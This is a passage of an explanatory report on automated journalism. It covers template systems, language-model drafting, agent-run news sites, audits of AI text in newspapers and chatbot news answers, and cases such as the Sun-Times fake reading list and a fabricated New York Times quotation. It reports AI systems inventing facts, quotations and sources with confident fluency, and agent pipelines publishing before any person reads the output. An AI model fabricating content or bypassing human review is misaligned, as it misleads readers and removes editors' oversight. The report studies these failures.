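# Automated journalism and audience trust: the risks of publishing without safeguards and the case for showing the work

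## What automated journalism is and how it is made

Automated journalism is news text that software produces wholly or partly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) used the term more narrowly, for programs that turn structured data, such as spreadsheet figures, into stories without human help once programmers have set the rules. Publishers have since adopted language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The term now covers four practices. In template journalism, software inserts data into sentences that people wrote beforehand. In shortening and translation, a language model reworks a journalist's finished story. In drafting from source documents, the model writes a first version from material such as a press release or the transcript of a council meeting. In agent-run journalism, a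 chain of programs called agents selects the subject, gathers the material and writes the story, and sometimes publishes it before anyone has read it.

Each practice follows the same basic steps of input, generation, editing and publication. Errors can arise in any of the first three. Human review means a person checks the automated text before publication and can change or stop it. Newsrooms differ considerably in when they do this review, and some skip it.

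### Templates filled from data

The Columbia Journalism Review guide traces the method to weather forecasting almost half a century before the guide's publication, when a program ranked the outputs of a forecasting model by importance and described them using about eighty stock phrases. Financial news services such as Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg later used templates to send clients rapid alerts. The method gained wider attention in July 2014, when the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began to automate its stories on companies' quarterly results.

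Apple's results of January 2015 show how an automated story is made. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, analysts at Zacks Investment Research go through official filings, share prices and press releases and build a feed of the numbers the AP wants. For Apple, the feed included a profit of $3.06 per share, against an average analysts' forecast of $2.60, and revenue of $74.6 billion, against a forecast of $67.38 billion. Wordsmith, a program from the company Automated Insights, then compares the results with the forecasts. Because Apple's profit per share was above the forecast, the AP's story ran under the headline "Apple tops Street 1Q forecasts". A profit of $2.50 would have led to "misses" or "falls short of". According to Nieman Reports, the AP set this vocabulary in advance, and the program varies the choice of words partly at random. A story can reach subscribers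 one minute after the data.

People do most of their work on an automated story before the software generates it, when they write the rules and enter the figures. The Tow Center's *For News Organizations* cites Tom Kent, then the AP's standards editor, who advised editors to read every automated story at first and move to occasional spot checks once the error rate is acceptable. The AP did this with its earnings reports.

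In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an interview on the AP's own site, the editor in charge of the AP's automation project reported that almost the only remaining errors came from a wrong number entered at the start. Another AP executive put the share of earnings stories with errors at about 7% before automation and about 1% after it. These are the agency's own estimates. Over the same change, the AP went from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to more than 3,000. At those rates, about 21 stories a quarter had errors before automation and about 30 did after it, so the number of faulty stories probably did not fall, though readers got ten times the coverage.

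Some of the remaining errors came from missing context rather than typing mistakes. In July 2015 an automated story wrongly reported that Netflix had missed expectations and that its share price had dropped 71% since January. Netflix had replaced each share with seven new ones, and the template had no rule for a stock split. Adjusted for the split, the price was seven times 29%, or 203%, of its January level, so the shares had roughly doubled in value. The story could be wrong even if every number in the input was correct, because the rules lacked a fact that any business reporter would have known. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* describes a later project that automated stories about election polls and had both problems. Most errors came from the source data, and the software quickly reached the limit of the context it could provide.

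The Apple story ended with a note that Automated Insights had generated it using data from Zacks. That line combined an AI label, which is a short notice that AI had a part in making an article, with a source list, which names the documents or reports the outlet used to make it. Publishers now often treat the two separately. The AP's note also linked to an explanation of how the automation worked.

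### The earthquake bot

The Los Angeles Times has used a template program called Quakebot since 2011. When the US Geological Survey (USGS) issues an earthquake alert, Quakebot puts the time, place and magnitude into a short story and saves it as a draft. A staff member reviews the draft and publishes it with one click. With Quakebot, the paper was the first to report a magnitude 4.4 earthquake in 2014, about three minutes after the programmer who built Quakebot felt the shaking.

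The editor's click proved to be a weak safeguard. In May 2015, sensors in northern California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS mistakenly reported three earthquakes in California, with magnitudes of 4.8 to 5.5. The Los Angeles Times published a story about each. According to the Columbia Journalism Review guide, the editor trusted the program and did not check the information. The USGS was also publishing a running count of tweets containing the word "earthquake", which stood at zero for all three events.

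A better-known false alarm followed on 21 June 2017. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been using new information to relocate the epicentre of a 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara, and USGS software treated the revision as a current event, Claims Journal (2017) reported. The software issued an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, and the Los Angeles Times published an automated story and a tweet, then retracted the story. There were reasons to doubt the alert. It was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, according to CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017). Nobody had posted about feeling the ground move, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). Such alert emails also carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. Quakebot had accurately reproduced a false input. A rule that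 rejected future dates would have stopped this story, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

### The same figures in a language model

When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, journalists gained a tool that needs neither templates nor structured data. If an editor pastes Apple's figures into a language model and asks for a short news story, the model breaks the request into small pieces of text, calculates how probable each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it and repeats. It will very likely write that Apple beat forecasts, because that is by far the most likely continuation of those figures. Current models rarely get such a simple comparison wrong.

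Unlike a template, the model is not confined to the figures it is given. It might add that demand for the iPhone drove the results. Many earnings stories contain a sentence like that, and it could be true, but the editor supplied no figures on iPhone sales. This is a hallucination, which means fluent output that is false or that the source material does not support. A template cannot make this particular mistake unless somebody has written a sentence about causes into it.

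Testing a template also differs from testing a language model. A faulty rule in a template gives the same wrong result whenever the same condition recurs, so a programmer can find and fix it. A language model may add an unsupported sentence to one draft and omit it from the next, even with identical input. But a model given Netflix's full press release might well have adjusted for the stock split even if no one had planned for one. This flexibility makes language models useful to a newsroom, but it also means that a reviewer has to check every sentence, not only the numbers.

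### Shortening and translation

A model can also turn an existing story into a summary, bullet points or a translation. The story has already been through a newsroom's normal checks, and an editor can compare the result with that single document. Any mistake in the original carries over, and new mistakes tend to come from lost qualifications. For example, an AP story gave Apple's revenue forecast for the next quarter as $52 billion to $55 billion. A summary that mentioned only the $55 billion would present the top of the range as the forecast.

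A summary can also be accurate but leave out useful detail. A generative AI program drafted *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* for the trade site The Media Copilot, and Abu-Fadel (2026) edited it. The article condenses *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a longer feature from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford. Kahn reported that an Italian outlet bans medical advice and dosage information. In the condensed version, the outlet "limits health coverage", which is correct but omits what the rule forbids.

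Automated translation can introduce errors of its own. The German word "Billion" means a million million, so a careless translation into German could multiply Apple's $18.02 billion profit by a thousand. Quotations are harder to translate than numbers. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How We're Using AI* (2025), the Chicago reporter Araceli Gómez-Aldana listed the tone of quotes, cultural understanding and dialect among her reasons for keeping a human reporter and editor involved. Checking these takes someone who reads both languages well, which is difficult for a newsroom that uses automated translation because it lacks such people.

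### Drafting from source documents

When the input is a transcript or a report, no journalist has yet decided what the story is. The model selects the story as it writes, so it can omit the important decision of a long meeting or present one speaker's allegation as fact. The input may also contain errors. Khari Johnson, a reporter at the Californian outlet CalMatters, told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses AI to transcribe interviews but always listens to the recording again to check for wrong words.

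Daily News, which Ancestry.com cofounder Paul Allen launched in October 2026, has built a franchise on this kind of drafting. Its sister site, Citizen Portal, collects government documents and transcripts of public meetings and picks out what looks newsworthy. Daily News then turns that material into local articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* (2026) counted 45 publications. Thirty-four had a human editor, who could choose how many of the decisions to make. The other 11 carried a notice that they had no local editor yet. The company uses AI to score each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but only after publication, so the scores can't stop errors from reaching readers.

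Other small outlets have a person check every draft before publication. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, that person is the editor-in-chief, who is the only human employee, Abu-Fadel reports. The founder of the Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, edits and fact-checks each draft about a town hall meeting. His impression is that the drafts are about 90% ready, but he still has to read each one in full to find what needs fixing.

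### Agents that select, research and write

An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of tasks with little human direction. Kahn cites a database that lists about 30 news outlets worldwide built around such agents. One is RuntimeWire, an American technology site that the entrepreneur Ryan Merket started in May 2026.

*How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes the process step by step. Every 30 seconds, a program looks for feeds, web pages and social media lists that are due for a visit, and stores what it finds there as candidate stories. For a post on X, it collects the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, to preserve the context. A small, fast language model then reviews up to 25 candidates at a time, discards duplicates and noise, and scores the rest. Candidates older than about 48 hours drop out. Other agents write up the selected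 stories, link them to the companies and people involved, and publish them immediately or on a schedule.

In August 2026 RuntimeWire reported details of a hack by OpenAI's own AI agents more than three hours before WIRED did. OpenAI had revealed the details in a talk at a security conference. Merket found the talk's live captions online and judged them newsworthy himself, and the story went up about six minutes after he passed the transcript to his system. So a person made the main editorial decision in the best-known case of agent-run journalism. The site's ethics page, quoted in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, promises that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". But Merket told WIRED that although he usually reads stories before they are published, he reads those the agents rate as a low legal risk only afterwards. A low legal risk doesn't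 mean a story is accurate, since an error such as a wrong funding figure may not harm anyone enough to sue.

Redazione Zero, the Italian outlet with the health rules, goes further. Two agents, one using Anthropic's models and the other OpenAI's, gather news separately each morning. The system selects and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers can block them. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals, but he does not approve stories before publication. The outlet had published four corrections by October 2026. One involved a misinterpreted fact-check, so the problem arose in the step meant to catch errors.

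Larger publishers have been more cautious. Mediahuis, a Belgian group with about 25 titles, is testing agents that commission, write, illustrate, legally check and fact-check routine news, but a human reviews and publishes each story, according to Tobitt in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*. WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026) cites media strategist Ezra Eeman's warning that fully autonomous systems remain unreliable. In tests reported in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2026), which used some 6,000 examples derived from real news, agents could retrieve relevant facts but had trouble planning a story and fitting the facts into it.

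### What newsrooms use AI for, and why

Most journalists use AI for more modest tasks. In a survey reported in Press Gazette's *How journalists are using AI in 2026* (2026), only 21% said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarising interviews (41%).

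The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* gives a finer breakdown, based on a survey of 1,004 journalists in late 2024. At least once a month, 49% used AI for transcription or captions, 33% for translation, 30% for copy-editing, 16% for parts of articles such as headlines, and 10% for first drafts. The figures are two years old, and use has probably grown since. They are also shares of journalists, not of articles, so a small group could account for a lot of text. And they depend on what people are willing to report about themselves, which is one reason researchers have also audited the text of American newspapers.

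Publishers automate partly for speed. An executive at Thomson Reuters said of financial news, "You can't compete if you don't automate." Publishers also want to cut costs, and one AI newsroom that WIRED describes costs about $1,000 a month to run. Larger organisations tend to say that automation frees journalists for better work. The AP estimated that it saved about 20% of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, and Mediahuis wants its 2,000 journalists to concentrate on interviews and investigations. But in Britain, the Reuters Institute found that frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel that they did too much low-level work. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether checking AI output adds to that work or whether overloaded journalists are more likely to turn to AI.

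Automated journalism can also cover news that nobody is paid to write. Before 2007 the print edition of the Los Angeles Times covered only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 homicides in Los Angeles County each year, usually the most sensational ones. Its reporters tried to cover them all on a blog but gave up in 2008 for lack of resources. From 2010 a template program used coroner's data to write a short item on every homicide, and crime reporters used these items as leads for fuller stories about the victims. Daily News is now attracting would-be editors from towns of a few hundred people, where there may be no reporter to follow up on such items.

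## How automated text gets the news wrong, and how often

The faulty template stories at the AP and the Los Angeles Times resulted from a bad input or a missing rule. A language model can also make errors when its source is correct. Some of these errors contradict the source, and others add information the source does not contain. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on AI-written medical notes, traces this distinction to earlier research on automatic summaries. Contradictions are easier to catch because an editor who finds the relevant passage will see the conflict. An addition has no matching passage, so the editor has to read the whole source to be sure the information isn't there.

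### How the errors arise

Most of the examples below come from two 2025 investigations. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues checked newspaper articles that a detection program had flagged as AI-written. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded four chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The EBU is an association of public broadcasters.

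Invented facts usually fill a gap, like the sentence about iPhone demand in the earlier Apple example. Perplexity, one of the four chatbots, stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither permits nor prohibits it. Training can encourage such answers. The BBC and EBU report cites researchers at OpenAI who argue that the usual tests reward a model for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty.

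A false quotation often starts as a paraphrase. A language model generates the words between quotation marks in the same way as any others. It often copies a passage exactly, but nothing in the process forces it to. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the head of their union said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's answer kept about the same meaning but quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". Russell and colleagues found the same problem in a newspaper article about a board of commissioners' meeting. Most of its quotations did not appear in the transcript, although many resembled things that people had said there.

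Software can attach a number from its source to the wrong thing. In the earlier example, a draft that gave Apple's quarterly revenue as $67.38 billion would be reporting the analysts' forecast instead of the actual $74.6 billion. An editor who searched the source for "67.38" would find it and might miss the error. Other wrong figures have no obvious origin. An article in a Los Angeles paper said that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The true figure was 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", so the software may have repeated a speaker's mistake.

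Many errors about time arise because a model's training data ends at some point, and the model may present what was true then as true now. The same Los Angeles article referred in 2025 to "former President Trump", which had been correct until that January. In May 2025 Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Searching for newer material doesn't always help, because the results can include old pages. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Models can also put events in the wrong order. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, when the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called this unfair to the police and expected it to bring a complaint.

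Automated text can also copy a source's words without quotation marks. NPR, the American public radio network, found this in one of Perplexity's answers and noted that it could count as plagiarism. A newsroom takes the same risk when it has a model rewrite another outlet's story. Russell and colleagues found signs of such rewriting when they looked for articles that appeared in more than one newspaper. The detector labelled 3.1% of the near-identical copies AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the copies with similar content but less closely matched wording.

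A model can also credit a claim to the wrong source. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". His economy minister had said it, and the article ChatGPT cited correctly named her as the speaker. A chatbot may also link to a page that does not support the sentence next to it. One answer about the pope linked to a Wikipedia entry on the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their study also includes nonexistent links and sources in its list of errors.

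### Why fluent text hides errors

A language model that lacks a fact tends to fill the gap with a sentence as smooth and specific as those around it, whereas a reporter would usually leave the gap in the draft or warn the editor. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, such as ones involving something that did not exist. The largest models gave their invented answers the details of real documentation, such as version numbers and quotations from manufacturers' manuals. In a news story, a full name and a job title could make an invented source look real.

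Newer models express doubt more often, but they still give most of their invented answers without any. In the same tests, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged 29% of their invented answers, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

The errors that reach print also tend to be plausible. One newspaper wrote in an article about its own history that it came out in print five days a week, when the correct number was two. Another wrote that a government programme would expire in 2030, when the correct year was 2027. Only someone who knew the facts or looked them up would notice either mistake.

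### An audit of American newspapers

Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Pangram scores an article segment by segment and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, so it flagged 9.1% as containing some AI text. A mixed label could mean that AI drafted some passages or only polished them.

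AI text was more common at smaller papers, but a paper's size is a poor guide to whether it uses AI. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. A minority of the small papers accounted for much of this gap. Half of the small papers had rates below 3%, while at least one had every article flagged. The comparison included only 24 large papers, and the difference between the two groups was not significant in a statistical test that gives less weight to extreme cases.

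Ownership seems to matter more. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two newspaper chains, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Some owners concentrate their AI use on one subject. At Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81% of weather articles, and the company discloses AI use for weather reports. Across all papers, weather had the highest average AI score (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). Articles on war, crime and religion scored between 4% and 6%.

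Pangram flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. The researchers' test suggests that machine translation doesn't explain the difference. When they used a model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's AI scores fell by an average of 13 percentage points. Pangram would therefore usually still classify a machine-translated human story as human. However, the researchers tried only one translation model, and other tools may leave different traces.

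Opinion pages were an exception to the low rates at large papers. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces that summer, against 0.7% of articles elsewhere in those papers. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Regular columnists had rates close to zero.

Readers could rarely have known about any of this. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure of AI use in 193. They also searched the newspapers' websites for a policy on AI. Twelve newspapers allowed its use, two banned it, and 186 had no public policy. The two with bans had apparently published AI text too, since every newspaper in the sample had a flagged article. Some of the undisclosed use may have been light editing, which a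 newsroom might not think it needs to disclose.

To compare accuracy, the researchers checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. The researchers counted any factual inaccuracy as a hallucination, including ordinary mistakes by reporters.

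The table applies these rates to 10,000 articles with the same mix as the audit.

| Detector's label | Articles | Share with a hallucination | Faulty articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 524 | 41% | 215 |
| Mixed | 391 | not sampled | unknown |
| Human-written | 9,085 | 5% | 454 |

Leaving out mixed articles, AI-generated articles are about 5% of the output but account for 215 of the 669 faulty articles, or about a third. With mixed articles included, articles containing any AI text would make up about 34% of the faulty ones if mixed articles had errors as rarely as human-written ones, and about 45% if they had errors as often as AI-generated ones. In either case, most faulty articles would still be human-written, because there are so many more human-written articles.

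Even with a rate of 41%, most of the text in AI-generated articles could be correct. The average article in the audit had perhaps 600 words, or about 30 sentences. If errors fell at random, one faulty sentence in 57 would be enough for 41% of such articles to contain at least one. At that rate, an editor would have to read dozens of correct sentences for every wrong one.

### How far the audit can be trusted

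False alarms by the detector, Pangram, cannot explain the 9%. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged 17,059. The researchers also tracked ten reporters who had been publishing since before ChatGPT and had several flagged articles in 2025. The flagged share of their work rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, so their personal styles alone don't explain the flags.

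Another detector, GPTZero, gives more reason for caution. Russell and colleagues ran it on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 labelled AI-generated. They suggest that the two programs treat mixed text differently, but that can explain only part of the disagreement, because the comparison already counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. If GPTZero was right about the other 108, about a fifth of the supposedly AI-generated articles were written by humans. That would lower the estimate of AI use but probably raise the estimated error rate of AI text, because accurate human articles would have diluted the sample of 100.

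The paper lists Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, among its authors' affiliations, and co-authors Bradley Emi and Max Spero also wrote the technical report on Pangram. The company sells AI detection, so it benefits from evidence that AI text is widespread. The test on older opinion pieces and the comparison with GPTZero are therefore more persuasive than the company's own claim of a 0.001% false-alarm rate.

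The accuracy comparison has more serious weaknesses. It has only 100 articles in each group, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and from 2% to 11% for human-written ones. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the uncertainty in the human error rate alone means that AI-generated articles could account for between about a sixth and about half of the faulty articles in the table.

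Two of the researchers agreed on 87% of articles when sorting them by topic, but the paper gives no such figure for the hallucination check. It also does not report whether reviewers knew how each article was labeled. If they did, they might have looked harder for errors in the AI articles. The paper does not report matching the two groups by topic or newspaper, either. A short-staffed newspaper may publish more mistakes whoever writes its stories, and it may also be more likely to use AI. These problems would have to be severe to explain the entire eightfold difference, so the AI-generated articles probably were less accurate. The exact multiple is much less certain, and it applies to the models and habits of summer 2025.

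### Chatbots answering news questions

The better-known study by the BBC and the EBU instead tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Their journalists graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of fact from opinion. Including answers to extra local questions, they evaluated more than 3,000 responses, according to the EBU's web page on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

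Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by the German broadcaster DW, states that chatbots misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. This overstates the result, because an answer could fail for giving no source even if every statement in it was true. The 20% that failed on accuracy is closer to an error rate. Gemini also raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24%. The four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

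The public broadcasters that graded the answers had a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and used the report to call for regulation. They also graded only AI answers, so the report has no human error rate for comparison. Still, many of the errors are easy to confirm, such as naming the wrong pope, and the same kinds appeared across countries and languages.

None of these rates can be taken as the error rate of newsroom copy. A chatbot has to interpret a stranger's question, find sources, choose which to use and answer at once, with no editor. The four chatbots refused to answer only 17 times across all the common and local questions. A journalist who has a model shorten a finished story has already done most of that work and can read the result before it is published. The rates are more relevant to agent-run sites that publish stories before a person has read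 them.

Chatbots were already improving when the study came out. The BBC had run a similar test on its own about six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the study, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is only a rough guide to the trend, because the earlier test used paid or business versions of three of the chatbots and the study used free ones.

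The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), a report on an EBU event that July, still relied on the 2025 figures. Other organisations have run newer tests with different questions. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, and did better than the search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

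Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Those mistakes resemble the ones from 2025, but the charity's questions and scoring differ from the EBU's, so the two tests can't show how much error rates have changed.

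### Narrow tasks and open ones

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of how often the models of late 2026 make mistakes in news summaries. The nearest recent figures come from programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist, and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0% of all packages named. The lowest rate was practically the same as that of the best model in a 2024 test. Newer models have since replaced these five, and naming a package from memory is very different from summarising a text. Still, the result suggests that models can become much more capable overall while a particular kind of invention stays about as common.

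The type of task probably affects error rates as much as the choice of model does. In the BBC and EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. The figure was 48% for answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same four chatbots answered both questions. The World Cup question has one short, stable answer that many sources give. To answer the trade war question, a chatbot has to choose among changing reports, separate facts from opinions and decide what counts as a trade war.

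A narrow newsroom task has similar advantages. When a model shortens a finished story, everything it needs is in the text, so it has few gaps to fill. Drafting an article from scattered material is more open-ended because the model also has to choose the facts and fit them together. Agents struggled with this in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*. *Beyond Literal Summarization* cites earlier research in which hallucinations increased when a task required long text or specialist knowledge.

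Length alone greatly affects how likely an article is to contain an error. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error and errors are independent, a five-sentence summary has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 40-sentence article has about a 33% chance. Longer articles are also likely to rely on more sources, which should raise the risk for each sentence.

Error counts can miss what a text leaves out, such as the lower end of Apple's revenue forecast in the earlier example. The reviewers in the newspaper audit looked for false claims, so an article that omitted the main decision of a council meeting could have been counted as accurate.

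## Published cases and the check that was missing in each

Most of the AI errors that have embarrassed newsrooms since 2023 were easy to check. For example, a reading list included books that did not exist, and a newspaper quoted words that were not in a politician's speech. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of such cases for Press Gazette, often with the editors' explanations. In some cases, nobody at the newspaper read the text before it ran. In others, somebody read it but did not compare it with its sources. In the rest, the editors did not know that a writer had used AI, or that the writer was not the person they claimed to be.

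### Nobody read it

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a "Summer reading list for 2025" in a supplement called Heat Index. Of the 15 books it recommended, 10 did not exist, according to PEN America, the writers' organisation. The list credited all 10 to real authors, including *Nightshade Market* to Min Jin Lee and *Boiling Point* to Rebecca Makkai, and gave each a description and a reason to read it. The Philadelphia Inquirer had run the same list a few days earlier.

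Three parties could have caught the mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that the freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI for research and not double-checking what it produced. He supplied the list to King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features evidently did not look up the titles either. The Sun-Times later told its readers that it had inserted the supplement without any review by its editorial team. Willison (2025) quotes an executive at the paper's owner, who explained that such inserts had not historically been reviewed, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher.

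The Sun-Times had lost a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months earlier (Connecticut Public, 2025). The buyouts may have made the paper more eager to use ready-made pages, but they do not explain the missing review, because the paper had not reviewed these inserts before then either.

Looking up 15 titles in a bookseller's catalogue would have taken perhaps half an hour. Readers noticed the problem almost at once. Futurism reported that a book podcaster posted the page on Instagram and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky. By Tuesday, Min Jin Lee had said that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing it.

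People then looked at the rest of the supplement. An article on hammocks cited sources that nobody could verify, and one on food trends quoted a Cornell University anthropologist who is not listed in the university's staff directory. Few readers would have questioned either article on its own. When a source is invented, there is no real person to deny the quote, as a famous novelist can deny having written a book.

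The Belgian edition of Elle is a less certain example. In 2025 fact-checkers at VRT NWS, the news service of the Flemish public broadcaster, found that AI had written all or part of more than half the articles on Elle's website over three months. The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines* reported that the articles carried the names of two invented writers, Marta Peeters and Sophie Vermeulen. At Psychologies, which Elle's publisher Ventures Media also owns, 44 of the 46 online articles in June carried the byline Femke. journalist.be's *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (2025), a report by the Flemish journalists' association, reported hundreds of AI-generated articles at the company's magazines.

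Ventures Media called it a test. After VRT's questions, it changed the author profiles and added a disclaimer to the articles, according to EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. It is unclear whether an editor read the articles before they went online, though 44 articles a month, about two per working day, would have been few enough to read. The scandal was about the false authors and the secrecy rather than any particular factual error. Sports Illustrated had faced similar criticism in 2023 over product reviews by writers with false names and AI-generated portraits.

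Labelling an invented writer as AI-generated removes the deception but does not give readers anyone to contact. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) describes We News, a site whose AI reporters and editors rewrite other outlets' stories for more than 100 Canadian cities. Their profiles are clearly labelled. When The Canadian Press tried to question them by chat, it received error messages, and an email to the site's contact address bounced.

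### Somebody read it, but not against its sources

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using its own AI program to help write short explainers on personal finance. Connie Guglielmo, then its editor-in-chief, said in a statement reproduced by Tobitt that editors generated an outline first, then expanded and edited the AI draft before publishing. Two months later, after outsiders found factual errors in one of the articles, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them.

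The 41 corrections varied in seriousness. Guglielmo wrote that a "small number" of articles needed substantial correction, while several others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. Editors can easily miss transposed numbers in particular. If a draft gives a savings account's interest rate as 4.53% when the bank's own page gives 4.35%, the wrong rate looks plausible, and an editor has to check the bank's page to find the error.

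CNET's editors gave their drafts only a nominal review, meaning that they did not compare the text with its sources. They had probably put more work into the drafts than many newsrooms do now, but that work went into improving the writing, while the errors were in the factual claims.

Even reporters who know a story well can miss errors in an automated version of it. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has a tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. McClatchy maintained that the reporters had confirmed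 the article was factual, and said an editor had changed the line after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. The paper did not publish a correction.

### Quotations nobody had said

Several of the best-known cases involved false quotations. On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and urging them to "resign their seats tonight" and run in by-elections the next day. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a direct quotation.

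The corrected article quotes a real speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who changes parties. The AI version, which Press Gazette prints alongside the real quotation, turned this proposal into a demand for immediate resignations. In the earlier Birmingham strike example, by contrast, the false quotation roughly kept the union leader's meaning.

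A reader named Iris questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication, in a reply to the reporter's post, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The false quotation had also run in the print edition. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that it stayed online until 1 May, 17 days after publication. The Times's editors wrote in a note on the article that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

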